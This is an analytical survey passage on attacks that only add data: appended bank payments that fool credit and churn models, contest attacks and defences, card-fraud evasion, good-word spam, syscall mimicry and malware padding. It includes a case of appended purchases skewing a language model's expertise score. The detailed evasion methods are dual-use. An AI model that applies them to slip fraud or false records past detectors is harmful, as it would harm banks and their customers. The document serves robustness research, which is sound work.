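The bank holds the history, so a client can't delete, replace or swap old payments, or add new ones among them. Returning a purchase doesn't erase the payment, because a refund normally appears as a new entry. In 2020, Fursov and colleagues proposed the edit set {AddToken} for bank clients, but this was too broad because it allowed a new payment anywhere in the history. In their 2021 study, they concentrate on payments added at the end.

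This limit applies to the record that exists when the attack begins. A client who plans months ahead can also skip a purchase, pay for it in cash or buy something else. Compared with the record that would otherwise have existed, the first two choices amount to Delete and the third to Replace. Fursov and colleagues don't test such a client, since their attacks start from a finished record.

An appended payment also stops being the last one once the client spends again. *FRAUDability* (2023) addresses this problem for a different attacker, a fraudster who makes payments from someone else's account. The attack inserts a fraudulent payment among the victim's real ones, then uses a substitute fraud detector to adjust it separately for every stretch of the record that contains it. It averages the results into one payment. The append attacks in the 2021 study are easier because the model reads the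 record immediately after the last added purchase.

A limit on input length could make Append more powerful. If a model uses only a client's most recent payments, then once the record reaches that limit, each new payment pushes out the oldest, and the client could remove old entries by buying more. In three of the four data sets in the 2021 study, the longest sequence has exactly 148 payments, which suggests a cut-off, though the paper doesn't discuss one.

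The client does have one advantage over someone editing text. A visit to a pharmacy can follow almost any other payment, whereas a word added to the end of a review has to continue the sentence. Fursov and colleagues make this point, and their perplexity figures support it. On one data set, payments drawn at random according to how common they are gave a perplexity of 3.02, while payments that a masked language model chose to fit their context gave a less plausible 4.28. This is partly because the attack flattened the language model's probabilities to get more varied suggestions, but the figures still suggest that a common purchase looks normal almost anywhere.

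### How the attacks choose payments

Fursov and colleagues used records from three large financial institutions. The accuracy in the table is for the target model before any attack.

| Data set | Prediction | Clients | Average payments per record | Merchant codes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | age group (four classes) | 29,973 | 86 | 187 | 56.2% |
| Age 2 | age group (four classes) | 6,886 | 42.5 | 409 | 66.3% |
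| Client leaving | leaves or stays | 5,000 | 48.4 | 344 | 67.2% |
| Credit scoring | defaults or repays | 332,216 | 268 | 400 | 86.2% |

They trained the target model on 65% of each data set and the attacker's substitute on the other 35%. In the main comparison, both were GRUs, recurrent networks similar to LSTMs.

One pair of attacks uses gradients. The replacement version, called FGSM after the fast gradient sign method, picks a payment at random and takes the substitute's embedding $e$ of its merchant code. It then moves every number in the embedding by a fixed step $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the substitute's loss $L$:

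$$e' = e + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e L).$$

The result usually doesn't match any real merchant code, so the attack replaces the payment's code with the one whose embedding is closest to $e'$. If the step is too small, the closest code is still the old one. The attack can take up to 30 steps and replaces several payments' codes one at a time.

Concat FGSM, the append version, adds random payments to the end of the record and applies the same procedure only to them. It can add and adjust them one at a time, or add several blanks and fill them together. It adds a fixed number of payments, which was six for credit scoring and four for the other data sets.

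The other pair relies on a masked language model trained on payment records. Sampling Fool hides random payments, draws replacements from the language model, and repeats this to produce 100 or 200 candidate records (the paper gives both numbers). It keeps the candidate that most harms the substitute model's prediction. Concat Sampling Fool, or Concat SF, instead draws new payments, usually two, and adds them to the end of the record. A sequential version chooses the first payment before considering the second.

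Both replacement attacks choose positions at random. CLARE and BAE, the text attacks described earlier, search for the positions that matter most, so a Replace attack on payments that also searched for them might have done better. Fursov and colleagues mention a brute-force attack with similar success but don't include it in their results tables.

### Four purchases against several replacements

The study measures success by "adversarial accuracy". In words, Fursov and colleagues define this as the share of records that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. However, their formula is

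$$AA = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{C(x_i) = C(x'_i)\},$$

which counts the records whose answer stays the same, whether or not it was right. Without an attack, this number is always 1, while the accuracy on Age 1 was only 0.562.

The results match the 2021 formula for the normalised accuracy drop (NAD), which for an attack with a fixed number of edits is the share of changed answers divided by the number of edits. Concat FGSM makes four edits and has an adversarial accuracy of 0.47 on Age 1, so its NAD should be $0.53/4 \approx 0.13$, as the paper reports. The attack therefore changed 53% of the answers. A reader who compared 0.47 with the original accuracy would think the attack had done very little.

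In the next table, "edits" is the average word error rate (WER), counted in payments, and "unchanged" is the adversarial accuracy. Lower is better for the attacker on both.

| Data set | Access | FGSM edits | FGSM unchanged | Concat FGSM edits | Concat FGSM unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | black-box | 1.79 | 0.49 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Age 2 | black-box | 3.46 | 0.21 | 4 | 0.19 |
| Client leaving | black-box | 8.69 | 0.47 | 4 | 0.46 |
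| Credit scoring | black-box | 8.43 | 0.67 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Age 1 | white-box | 2.51 | 0.00 | 4 | 0.00 |
| Age 2 | white-box | 2.40 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Client leaving | white-box | 6.51 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.35 |
| Credit scoring | white-box | 8.43 | 0.02 | 6 | 0.14 |

Without access to the target model, appending was about as effective as replacing on three data sets and clearly more effective on credit scoring. The two attacks didn't make the same number of edits, but the difference doesn't always favour appending. On the data set for predicting which clients will leave, four added payments worked as well as nearly nine replacements.

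Full access to the model helped the replacement attack more than the appending attack. On the client-leaving data, replacing payments changed 91% of the model's answers and appending them changed 65%. On credit scoring, the figures were 98% and 86%. An attacker working from a substitute model seems to lose most of the benefit of being able to change old payments. One set of credit-scoring edit counts may be a copying error, because all three attacks that replace payments have exactly the same averages in the black-box and white-box tables.

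Concat SF, which adds payments, needed fewer edits than Sampling Fool, which replaces them. On the client-leaving data, two added payments changed 38% of the model's answers, while an average of almost 15 replacements changed 31%. On Age 1, two additions changed 51% and about 13 replacements changed 55%.

These results are strong, but weaker than Fursov and colleagues claim in their summary. They write that changing at most two payments on average fools the model with a probability of at least 0.8. Only one of the 23 black-box results in their main comparison meets both conditions. The sequential version of Concat SF changed 88% of the model's answers on Age 2 with two payments. The other attacks that averaged two edits or fewer changed between 38% and 75% of the answers.

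The share of changed answers also doesn't measure lost accuracy, because with only two classes, changing a wrong answer makes it right. The client-leaving model classified about 67% of clients correctly before the attack, and Concat FGSM changed 54% of its answers. The model's accuracy after the attack could be anywhere from about 13%, if every change affected a right answer, to about 79%, if the changes corrected every mistake. The true figure is probably nearer 13%, because the attack is designed to raise the model's loss.

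A loan applicant needs the model's prediction to change from "defaults" to "repays". The study counts changes in both directions together, so we can't tell how often the attack would have helped a client who was about to be refused.

Some of the models' predictions may have been easy to change. On Age 1, the black-box Concat FGSM attack changed more than half of the predictions but lowered the model's confidence by only 0.07 on average, which suggests that many were near-ties. Fursov and colleagues note that attacks work best on borderline cases. These cases may be the ones that matter most to a bank. But the study doesn't report how many predictions change when a client makes four ordinary purchases, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect required an attack.

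The length of a client's history also matters. On the client-leaving data, attacks on clients with long histories succeeded less often, and the successful ones needed more added payments. A long history contains more evidence that an attacker who can only append payments can't remove.

It was important to design these attacks around Append from the beginning, because running an unrestricted attack and then discarding every result that a client couldn't produce can make a model look much safer than it is. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches using a white-box attack on loan applications. Discarding invalid results left an average of 3.7 successful attacks, while applying the rules during the search produced 2,832.3 with the same limit on the size of the changes. Their test changed fields in single records, not payment histories, but the same problem would arise if someone ran a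 Replace attack and kept only the results whose changes all happened to fall at the end.

### If the attacker guesses the wrong type of model

A client is unlikely to know what kind of network the bank uses. Fursov and colleagues therefore also paired substitute and target models of different types, including a convolutional network (CNN). The table gives the adversarial accuracy for Concat FGSM. The paper has no Age 2 result for the last pairing.

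| Data set | GRU target, GRU substitute | LSTM target, CNN substitute | CNN target, GRU substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Age 2 | 0.19 | 0.80 | – |
| Client leaving | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Credit scoring | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The LSTM results only partly support the team's conclusion that attacks become much less effective when the substitute model's architecture differs from the target's. The share of changed answers fell from 81% to 20% on Age 2, and the attack weakened less on credit scoring. On Age 1, however, the attack did better with the mismatched substitute, and on the client-leaving data its success hardly changed.

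The comparison changes the target model as well as whether the substitute shares its architecture. An LSTM may be easier or harder to fool than a GRU on a given data set. A fair test would attack the same LSTM with both an LSTM substitute and a CNN substitute, but the paper doesn't include the attack with the LSTM substitute.

Fursov and colleagues suggest that appended payments still work against recurrent networks because these networks give more weight to the end of a sequence. That may be part of the explanation, but appended payments also changed 98% of the CNN's answers on Age 1, even though the team expects a CNN to treat all positions alike. Apparently, a model can be vulnerable to appended payments without giving more weight to recent ones.

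### Added payments are easy to detect

Appending hurts the attacker much more by making the attack easier to detect than by making it less successful. Fursov and colleagues trained a GRU to tell attacked records from real ones, using equal numbers of both, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the detector's accuracy.

| Data set | Sampling Fool (replaces) | FGSM (replaces) | Concat SF (appends) | Concat FGSM (appends) |
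|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 50.0% | 49.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Age 2 | 62.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Client leaving | 66.1% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Credit scoring | 42.2% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

The purchases that Concat FGSM adds clearly reveal the attack. On Age 1, it used only 8% of the merchant codes, or about 15 of the 187. Only 11% of its added payments had a code that already appeared in the client's record, and the perplexity was 17.76, about four times that of Sampling Fool. The attack added the same few kinds of purchase, which strongly affect the model, to every client's record.

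The detector caught Concat SF almost as reliably, which is harder to explain. Concat SF used 77% of the codes, and its perplexity of 6.01 was lower than the 7.49 for codes drawn with equal probability. The position of the false payments probably helped the detector. If they are at the end of every attacked record, it can learn to check only the last few entries, whereas Sampling Fool scatters its changes through the record. The study doesn't test this explanation, which could be done, for example, by adding a few ordinary payments after the false ones.

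The team proposes that banks discard records that the detector flags. This would be harder than the table suggests, because real attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of a bank's 100,000 clients are attackers, and the detector misclassifies 0.9% of both honest and attacked records, in line with its accuracy on the client-leaving data. It would flag about 900 honest clients along with the 10 attackers. The bank could examine these cases by hand, but it could hardly discard all of their records. The paper also doesn't report how well a detector trained on one attack recognises another.

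Retraining the target is another possible defence. Fursov and colleagues added attacked records with the correct labels to the Age 2 training data and averaged the results over 10 runs. About 15,000 such records were enough to make the model resist most of the attacks, though it had to be retrained separately for each one. Fifteen thousand is a large number for this data set, 65% of which is fewer than 4,500 clients. Sampling Fool still worked after retraining, though less well, and it held up best against both defences. However, it requires changes to old payments, and a bank client can only add new ones, so the append-only limit favours the bank here.

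### How much does the client have to spend?

An attack on a loan model is useful only if the purchases cost less than the client gains. Fursov and colleagues tested this on Age 1 by using Concat FGSM to add a single payment and varying its maximum amount. The paper doesn't state the currency.

| Maximum amount | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 |
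| 5,000 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

The attack worked at every limit, but it changed 80% to 91% of the model's answers with limits up to 1,000 and 95% to 99% with higher ones. The team still concludes that the limit makes no difference, because the model gets most of its information from the merchant code. Some of the variation must come from the search, because the attack did worse with a limit of 1,000 than with a limit of 300. A perfect search could not do worse, since every purchase allowed under the lower limit is also allowed under the higher one.

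A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't say whether the attacker in the spending test had access to the target model. In the main black-box test on the same data, four added payments left 47% of the answers unchanged, so it would be surprising if one payment left only 1% to 20% unchanged under the same conditions. In the white-box test, four payments left practically none unchanged, which fits much better. The spending test was therefore probably white-box, and it doesn't show that a client who knows nothing about the bank's model could fool it with one cheap purchase.

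The client also faces practical obstacles besides price. Only a few merchant codes have a strong effect, so the client has to find a shop that has one of those codes and sells something cheap enough. The attacks specify a code and an amount but not a time, and a bank that uses timestamps might notice several unusual purchases in one evening.

### Larger models and newer tests

The networks in the 2021 study are small by current standards. Payment companies now train foundation models, which learn general patterns from very large numbers of transactions before being adapted to particular tasks. Visa's model, described in *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *CADENCE* (2026) summarises another model, PRAGMA, which was trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users and adapted to credit scoring and fraud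 detection. Ant International's model has about 7 billion parameters. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* that it reduced losses by 37.88% relative to an existing system in a four-month test on the company's payment platform.

No published study appears to have tested appended payments against these models or any other transformer trained on bank records, so the 2021 success rates may not apply to them. A larger model might rely less on a few merchant codes, but nobody seems to have checked.

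The most direct follow-up is *Looking around you* (Sokerin, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2025), which tests Concat FGSM against a model that predicts which clients will leave. The model was first trained to produce similar representations for different parts of the same client's history. One version also received a summary of other clients' recent behaviour, which an attacker's own purchases barely affect. This version's performance fell less under attack than that of the one without the summary.

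The protection may be incomplete, because the summary in the best-performing version gives more weight to clients who resemble the one being scored. An attacker's purchases can still influence the summary by changing which clients count as similar. Sokerin and colleagues also found that weak attacks had no more effect than random purchases, because the gradient step was too small to reach a different merchant code. They tried a transformer in other experiments but don't mention one in their description of the attack.

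*Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) reports that an ordinary transformer's accuracy fell to 69.8% under a gradient attack, while the paper's own model kept 89.2%. The attack slightly changes the numerical features that a model receives, and a client who can only make new purchases may be unable to make those changes.

The closest recent test of a buyer who can only append purchases comes from online shopping. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model read a person's private records and issue a certificate about them, such as a score for expertise in electronics based on Amazon purchases. Its cost function is a price list of the kind described earlier. If the attacker only adds purchases to the end of the existing history, the attack costs the total price of those purchases. Any other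 change has infinite cost.

The researchers attacked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, with full access to it. The attack fills the budget with copies of a cheap purchase, then tries replacing them with other products and keeps the replacements that push the model away from the correct score. Because expertise has no objective measure, the researchers took scores from three larger language models and treated the nearest one as correct.

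The histories had 20 purchases worth $550 on average. Without an attack, the model's score was off by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. An attack with a $20 budget raised the error to 1.24 points, and one with a $100 budget raised it to 1.75. The attack was generally most effective with a single added purchase, though Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that their simple search may have handled longer additions badly. When they let the attacker insert any text instead of only real purchases, the attacker could move the score by any amount at no cost.

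This example suggests that a language model can also be sensitive to one well-chosen purchase, although it uses a shopping history rather than a bank record, and a one-point shift on an expertise score is less serious than a wrong loan decision. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest a defence specifically against appending, in which the model could ignore purchases until they reach a certain age, so an attacker would have to buy well in advance.

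## How far do limits on number, amount and knowledge weaken attacks on bank models?

Altering ten payments per client made one bank model rank borrowers worse than guessing, but only when the attacker had the model itself. The same number of changes did little damage when the attacker chose them using a different type of model. Card thieves face another problem, because they want a particular payment to go through and can lose a card with each failed attempt.

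### A competition with ten changes per client

The ten-change results come from the 2023 competition described by Zaytsev and colleagues. The organisers trained the target, a GRU, on the records of 50,000 bank clients, about 4% of whom had defaulted. It used each client's last 300 payments to estimate the risk of default, defined as falling at least 90 days behind on a debt. Participants received the network and 7,080 records with known outcomes. In the attack track, they altered the records of 4,200 other clients to make the network's predictions worse.

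In the Data Fusion Contest, an attack could change up to ten payments per client, according to Zaytsev and colleagues. Under the official rules, in *Contest legeng*, participants could alter only the merchant code and amount of existing payments, and could not add or delete any. The new amount had to lie within the range for its merchant code, which the organisers narrowed slightly with a factor of 0.95. Zaytsev and colleagues describe the organisers' own simple attack as adding ten payments from a typical client of the opposite class, but given these rules, it probably overwrote ten existing payments.

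The contest rules allowed only Replace edits, and each payment had to keep its date and currency. A bank client has almost the opposite powers, since they can only append payments. An attacker under the contest rules would need access to the bank's data, and the rules don't specify how they would get it.

The competition measured damage by the fall in ROC AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen client who repaid. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A model that scores below 0.5 tends to rank defaulters as less risky than clients who repaid.

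The network scored about 0.70 before any attack, and the organisers' simple attack lowered this only to about 0.69. The 58 participants in the attack track submitted 649 solutions, and the best lowered the score to about 0.25. Zaytsev and colleagues estimate that two weeks with the model are enough to break it completely.

A score of 0.25 suggests that the best attackers could change clients' risk scores almost at will. They didn't know which of the 4,200 clients had defaulted, but they could see which ones the network rated as risky, make those look safe, and make the others look risky. Reversing the network's ranking would give a score of 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. The best attack scored slightly lower, perhaps because the records with known outcomes helped the attacker guess who would default. A real loan applicant would only want to look safer, so the score doesn't measure how many risky applicants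 would have received a loan.

### The same ten changes with less knowledge

In the final tournament of the Data Fusion Contest, the ten best attack teams altered a new set of records without seeing the models they were attacking. The organisers then ran these records through models from the ten best defence teams. On the leaderboard, the best attack lowered ROC AUC by an average of 0.057 and the tenth best by 0.017. The targets were both unknown and defended, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the attackers' lack of knowledge or the defences mattered more.

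Later tests by Zaytsev and colleagues help separate the two. Each attack in the table used a particular model to choose its ten changes. "Boosting" is gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The figures are ROC AUC after the attack.

| Target | No attack | Random changes | Chosen with the original network | Chosen with boosting | Chosen with the winner's boosting ensemble |
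|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.692 | 0.688 |
| Network averaged over shuffled records | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.711 | 0.713 |
| Boosting | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.378 | 0.604 |
| Five boosting models | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.747 | 0.535 | 0.725 |
| Boosting with a filter | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.756 | 0.716 | 0.751 |

The original network had no defence in any of these tests. Ten random changes lowered its performance by 0.003, ten chosen using a boosting model lowered it by 0.011, and ten chosen using the network itself lowered it by 0.308. The edit set and budget were the same each time, so nearly all of the damage came from access to the target.

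Knowing only the type of model gave attackers an intermediate advantage. The winner's ensemble, made of other boosting models, lowered the single boosting model's score by 0.138, over a third of the 0.363 drop that direct access made possible.

A tighter limit on the number of changes would not have protected the bank much against an attacker with access to the model. On a second data set, about clients leaving a bank, three changes lowered a network's score from 0.767 to 0.369, and five lowered it to 0.335. When the attacker chose the changes using a boosting model instead of the network, three changes lowered the score to 0.719 and five to 0.712, so the two extra changes helped this attacker less.

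Differences in method may explain why these results seem to conflict with the high black-box success rates in the 2021 study by Fursov and colleagues. That study counted changed answers, and a borderline answer can change without much effect on the ranking that ROC AUC measures. In its main comparison, the attacker's substitute model was also the same type of network as the target.

We can't tell from the competition how much of the attackers' power came from their edit set, because everyone used Replace and nobody ran the same attacks with Append.

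### How the winners attacked and defended

The winning attack starts by training 100 boosting models that use only merchant codes and amounts, the two fields it may change. Each model uses a different set of summary features, such as total spending under one code. Alone, each model predicts default worse than the original network, but together they approximate a range of possible target models.

The attack then picks its changes one at a time. At each step, it generates 10,000 possible changes, scores them with either the original network or the ensemble, chosen at random, and keeps the most damaging one. With 300 payments and about 1,000 merchant codes, there are about 300,000 possible single changes even if amounts are ignored, so the attack found good ones while trying only a small share of them.

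The organisers supplied a simple defence that makes several copies of a record, shuffles each one and removes a tenth of its payments, then averages the original network's predictions for them. This slightly improved the score on unattacked records, which suggests that the order of payments hardly helps to predict default. Changes chosen using the original network barely lowered the averaged network's score. But the only attack aimed at the averaged network used gradients, which random shuffling probably makes unreliable. A stepwise search might have done better.

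The winning defence team trained boosting models to imitate the averaged network using about 400 summary features. One version combined five models. Two ordinary models had a weight of 0.5 each, and three models that used no feature an attacker could change had a weight of 1 each. An attacker therefore could not affect the models that held three-quarters of the total weight. The protected features are useful on their own, since a model that used only these features scored 0.69 on one half of the data and 0.63 on the other.

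The team's other version added a filter, a boosting model that checks each payment separately and removes any that look altered. This version was the most robust model in the tests and never scored below 0.71. However, the team had trained the filter on examples of such attacks, and none of the attackers tried to get past it.

The five-model defence works because the contest didn't allow attackers to change dates, currencies or the number of payments, so the models could rely on them. A client who makes new purchases chooses their dates and can sometimes choose their currency, which would make at least some of these features unsafe to rely on.

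Ignoring the order of payments might not help much against such a client either. If the client's record already has 300 payments, ten new ones push out the ten oldest. For a model that ignores both order and dates, this is the same as replacing the ten oldest payments with any ten the client chooses. Append would then allow some of the same edits as Replace, though the competition did not test this.

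### A thief in someone else's account

For a thief, an added payment is the purpose of the attack because it brings in money. The thief in *FRAUDability* has taken over accounts on a shopping platform and can choose the amount, item type and time of a new purchase. *FRAUDability* uses real purchases from 2010 to 2012, limited to the 6,405 users with at least 30 each.

The fraud detector reads ten purchases at a time. A fraudulent purchase first appears as the latest of the ten and moves back one place each time the victim buys something else. The fraud counts as undetected only if the detector accepts every group of ten that contains it. The thief's substitute detector is an LSTM that is trained to compress and reconstruct normal histories and flags those it reconstructs badly. The target in the main test is a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around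 normal data.

The table gives the results for randomly chosen victims. The two simple methods serve as baselines.

| How the thief chooses the purchase | Undetected | Average detection time (0–10) | Money stolen per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.33% | 2.40 | €215 |
| Forecast of the victim's next amount | 36.00% | 3.55 | €245 |
| Adversarial, to delay detection | 92.84% | 9.21 | €2,532 |
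| Adversarial, to maximise profit | 87.44% | 7.18 | €2,747 |

The attack that aimed for profit made about 8% more money than the one that aimed for late detection, but the detector caught more of its purchases. The researchers also trained a model on data from 1,921 users to predict which accounts the detector protects badly. When the thief attacked only those accounts, the undetected share rose from 24% to as much as 38% for random purchases, and from 93% to as much as 99% for the late-detection attack.

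The detection times add little information. They are measured in purchases, and the formula counts an undetected fraud as 10. If 92.84% of frauds go undetected, the average should be at least 9.28, slightly more than the reported 9.21, so the researchers probably calculated it a little differently.

A real thief would probably also have a lower success rate. To adjust the purchase, the attack uses groups of ten that sometimes include the victim's later purchases, which a thief can't know in advance. It is also unclear which detector judged the results, because the paper names the target when describing the experiment but the thief's substitute when defining the success rate. If the substitute judged them, the 92.84% success rate comes from a white-box test.

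### Money as the budget

A limit on the number of edits treats every target as equally valuable. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that a fraudster cares about profit instead. Like Dalvi and colleagues, they weigh the cost of an attack against its gain, but the gain can differ from one record to the next. If $c(x, x')$ is the cost of changing the record $x$ into $x'$, and $g(x')$ is what the attacker earns when $x'$ gets through, the attacker's profit (which they call utility) is

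$$u = g(x') - c(x, x').$$

The attacker goes ahead only if the profit is at least some margin $\tau$. If the changes don't affect the gain, this is the same as

$$c(x, x') \le g(x) - \tau.$$

The attacker's budget therefore depends on the target. With a margin of $50, an attacker would spend up to $150 to get a $200 fraud past the detector, and up to $1,950 for a $2,000 fraud. A defence that raises the cost of evasion to $200 for every fraud would stop the smaller one but leave the larger one very profitable.

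Kireev and colleagues retrain the model on attacked records, allowing costlier attacks on records that are worth more to the attacker. They report that a defence with the same cost limit for every record can make a model less robust against attackers who value some records more than others. Their profit-based defence performed well against both these attackers and those with a fixed budget.

The bank has to estimate the attacker's costs, but a lower bound is enough, because a model that resists an attacker with those costs also resists any attacker with higher costs.

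The attack changes one field of a record at a time, choosing the change that moves the classifier's score most per unit of cost. This simple stepwise search was enough, as in the bank competition. On a set of about 600,000 financial transactions, a broader search that kept 10 or 100 partial solutions at each step did no better, to within a percentage point.

In this fraud data, the attacker can change the card type, the email domain and the device type, but not the amount. In a set of home-loan applications, the attacker can change 28 of the 33 fields, which is a looser limit than those Zeng and colleagues set in *FraudBench*.

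### When every query is a real payment

The attacker in Kireev and colleagues' work can test thousands of variants on the target before using one. A card thief usually can't, because each test is an attempted payment and a refusal may get the card blocked. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, design an attack for this situation. They divide the fields of a payment into three groups:

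$$x = \langle x_c, x_k, x_u \rangle.$$

The thief controls the fields in $x_c$, such as the amount, and knows but can't change those in $x_k$, such as the card number. The thief doesn't know the fields in $x_u$, which include summaries that the bank calculates from earlier payments with the same card or at the same terminal. Kireev and colleagues instead assume that the amount is fixed and the card type can be changed.

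Earlier attacks on the fraud detector BankSealer avoided the problem of unknown payment history by assuming that the thief had put malware on the victim's device and could read past payments. Lunghi and colleagues point out that installing malware is much harder than stealing a card.

The attack needs neither the victim's history nor any training data. It uses reinforcement learning, a method of learning from rewards by trial and error. The program chooses values for the fields it controls, observes whether the payment goes through, and adjusts the probabilities it will use to choose values next time.

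The next table gives the share of fraudulent payments that got past two detectors in a simulation, averaged over the first 300 and the first 4,000 attempts. One detector used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other used a neural network. Both also rejected payments with extreme values.

| Fields outside the thief's control | Forest, 300 attempts | Forest, 4,000 attempts | Network, 300 attempts | Network, 4,000 attempts |
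|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 75% | 72% | 89% |
| Terminal history | 12% | 53% | 64% | 91% |
| Customer history | 32% | 74% | 79% | 92% |
| Both histories | 24% | 28% | 80% | 97% |

The last row is the most realistic case for someone with a stolen card. This thief learned almost nothing from 4,000 attempts against the forest, since the 28% success rate is close to the 26% from a simpler attack that draws values at random from a range based on genuine payments. Against the network, the thief got 97% of payments through. A standard test would not have revealed this difference, because the forest caught 82% of ordinary frauds and the network caught 81%.

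The thief did better against the network when it controlled fewer fields. The cause must be an imperfect search, as with BAE's combined attack on question types. Fewer fields are presumably easier to learn.

A limit on the number of attempts further protects the forest. Even the thief with full control failed in 85% of the first 300 attempts against it, so about 255 payments were refused and possibly as many cards were blocked. The limit protects the network much less, because most payments got through from the start.

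The forest was less safe on real European card payments from 2013. With three-quarters of the fields outside the thief's control, 64% of the fraudulent payments still got past the forest across 4,000 attempts, compared with 96% for the network. Anonymisation had removed the meaning of most fields, so Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which ones the thief could control. We therefore can't tell whether a real thief could control the fields that mattered.

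All of these attacks leave the detector unchanged, but banks retrain their detectors on new payments. The thesis *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* studies fraudsters who exploit this retraining by varying the amount of their payments, the number, or both, while the bank retrains every week or two. In that setting, a payment that gets through can also make later fraud harder to detect.

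## Where else can an attacker only add?

Bank clients can add payments but can't change or delete past ones, because the bank keeps the records. Other attackers only add because they need the parts they would like to remove, or because those parts belong to someone else. In the fields below, additions alone often fooled models that had no special protection against them. One simple defence against add-only attackers is a model whose suspicion score never falls when something is added. Under the right conditions this stops the attacks completely, but it usually makes the model less accurate when nobody is attacking it.

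### Good words in spam

A spammer can delete any word, but the message is useless without the advertisement. In a good-word attack, the spammer leaves the advertisement alone and adds words typical of legitimate email. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many added words it takes to get spam past a filter.

As in their other 2005 study, they attacked filters trained on Hotmail messages, here a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression. Both add up the weights of the words in a message and block it if the total is above a threshold. In the naive Bayes filter, the weight of a word $w$ is roughly

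$$\log \frac{P(w \mid \text{spam})}{P(w \mid \text{legitimate})},$$

which is negative if the word is more common in legitimate email. Words with negative weights can therefore cancel out the evidence in the advertisement.

An attacker who can't test messages on the filter has to guess which words these are. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their messages with them. The most common words in ordinary English worked, but the attacker needed at least 845 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. Far fewer words were enough when the attacker chose ones that are much more common in news articles or online discussions than in spam. The first row of the table gives the best result for such words, and the other two rows are for attackers who send test messages.

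| How the attacker finds words | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Logistic regression: words | Logistic regression: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public texts | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Takes the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Looks for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

To find good words by testing, the attacker turns a legitimate message into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The attacker then adds dictionary words one by one to this barely blocked message, and any word that gets it through is a good word.

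The figures for guessing overstate the attacker's success because a real attacker wouldn't know which texts to take words from. Words from Reuters news gave the best result against naive Bayes, but the attacker needed 735 of them against the logistic regression.

The logistic regression missed 31% less spam on ordinary mail, but it was easier to fool with test messages. Some words had large negative weights, so an attacker who finds them needs to add very few.

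Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%. After training on attacked messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. But the spammer apparently kept using the same word lists, so the test doesn't show how a retrained filter would do against a spammer who looks for new words.

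### Harmless calls among harmful ones

A program uses system calls to ask the operating system to do things such as open a file. Some intrusion detectors record the order of these calls during normal use and raise an alarm at unfamiliar sequences. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied the detector pH, which looks for unfamiliar patterns within runs of six calls.

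In what Wagner and Soto call a mimicry attack, the attacker has already taken control of a program and needs certain system calls to do any damage. The attacker can't simply delete these calls, but can put others between them so that the whole trace looks normal. Wagner and Soto found that almost every kind of system call can serve as harmless filler.

The initial attack used three calls that could not appear in any sequence pH considered normal, so pH would have registered them whatever filler surrounded them. Wagner and Soto therefore designed a variant that did similar damage without these calls. It needed eight calls, and their search program padded it to about 135, which left no patterns unfamiliar to pH.

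An added call can hide an unfamiliar run of calls by breaking it up, but it can't hide a call that is suspicious in every context. The attack had to change the necessary calls as well as add others, so it was not a pure Add attack. Wagner and Soto checked only one attack on one server program, and they compared the padded sequence with the record of normal behaviour without running it against a protected machine.

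### Programs that must still run

Changing an arbitrary byte of a malicious program will probably break it, and removing code may remove the harmful behaviour. An attacker can avoid both problems by adding material that the program never uses. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which nine out of ten studies on evading malicious PDF detectors used attackers who could only add.

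Many detectors use only an unordered list of a program's features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls, much like a spam filter that ignores word order. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested such detectors on 224,965 Android apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024. They trained the detectors on apps from the first year, updated them every month, and attacked them over the last 30 months.

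Each attack could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. An attacker with full access to the detector hid at least 95.7% of the malware the detector would otherwise have caught. This held for all but one of the earlier detectors without a guarantee against additions; for that one, the figure was 64.4%. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector and added pieces at random still hid 62.3% on average.

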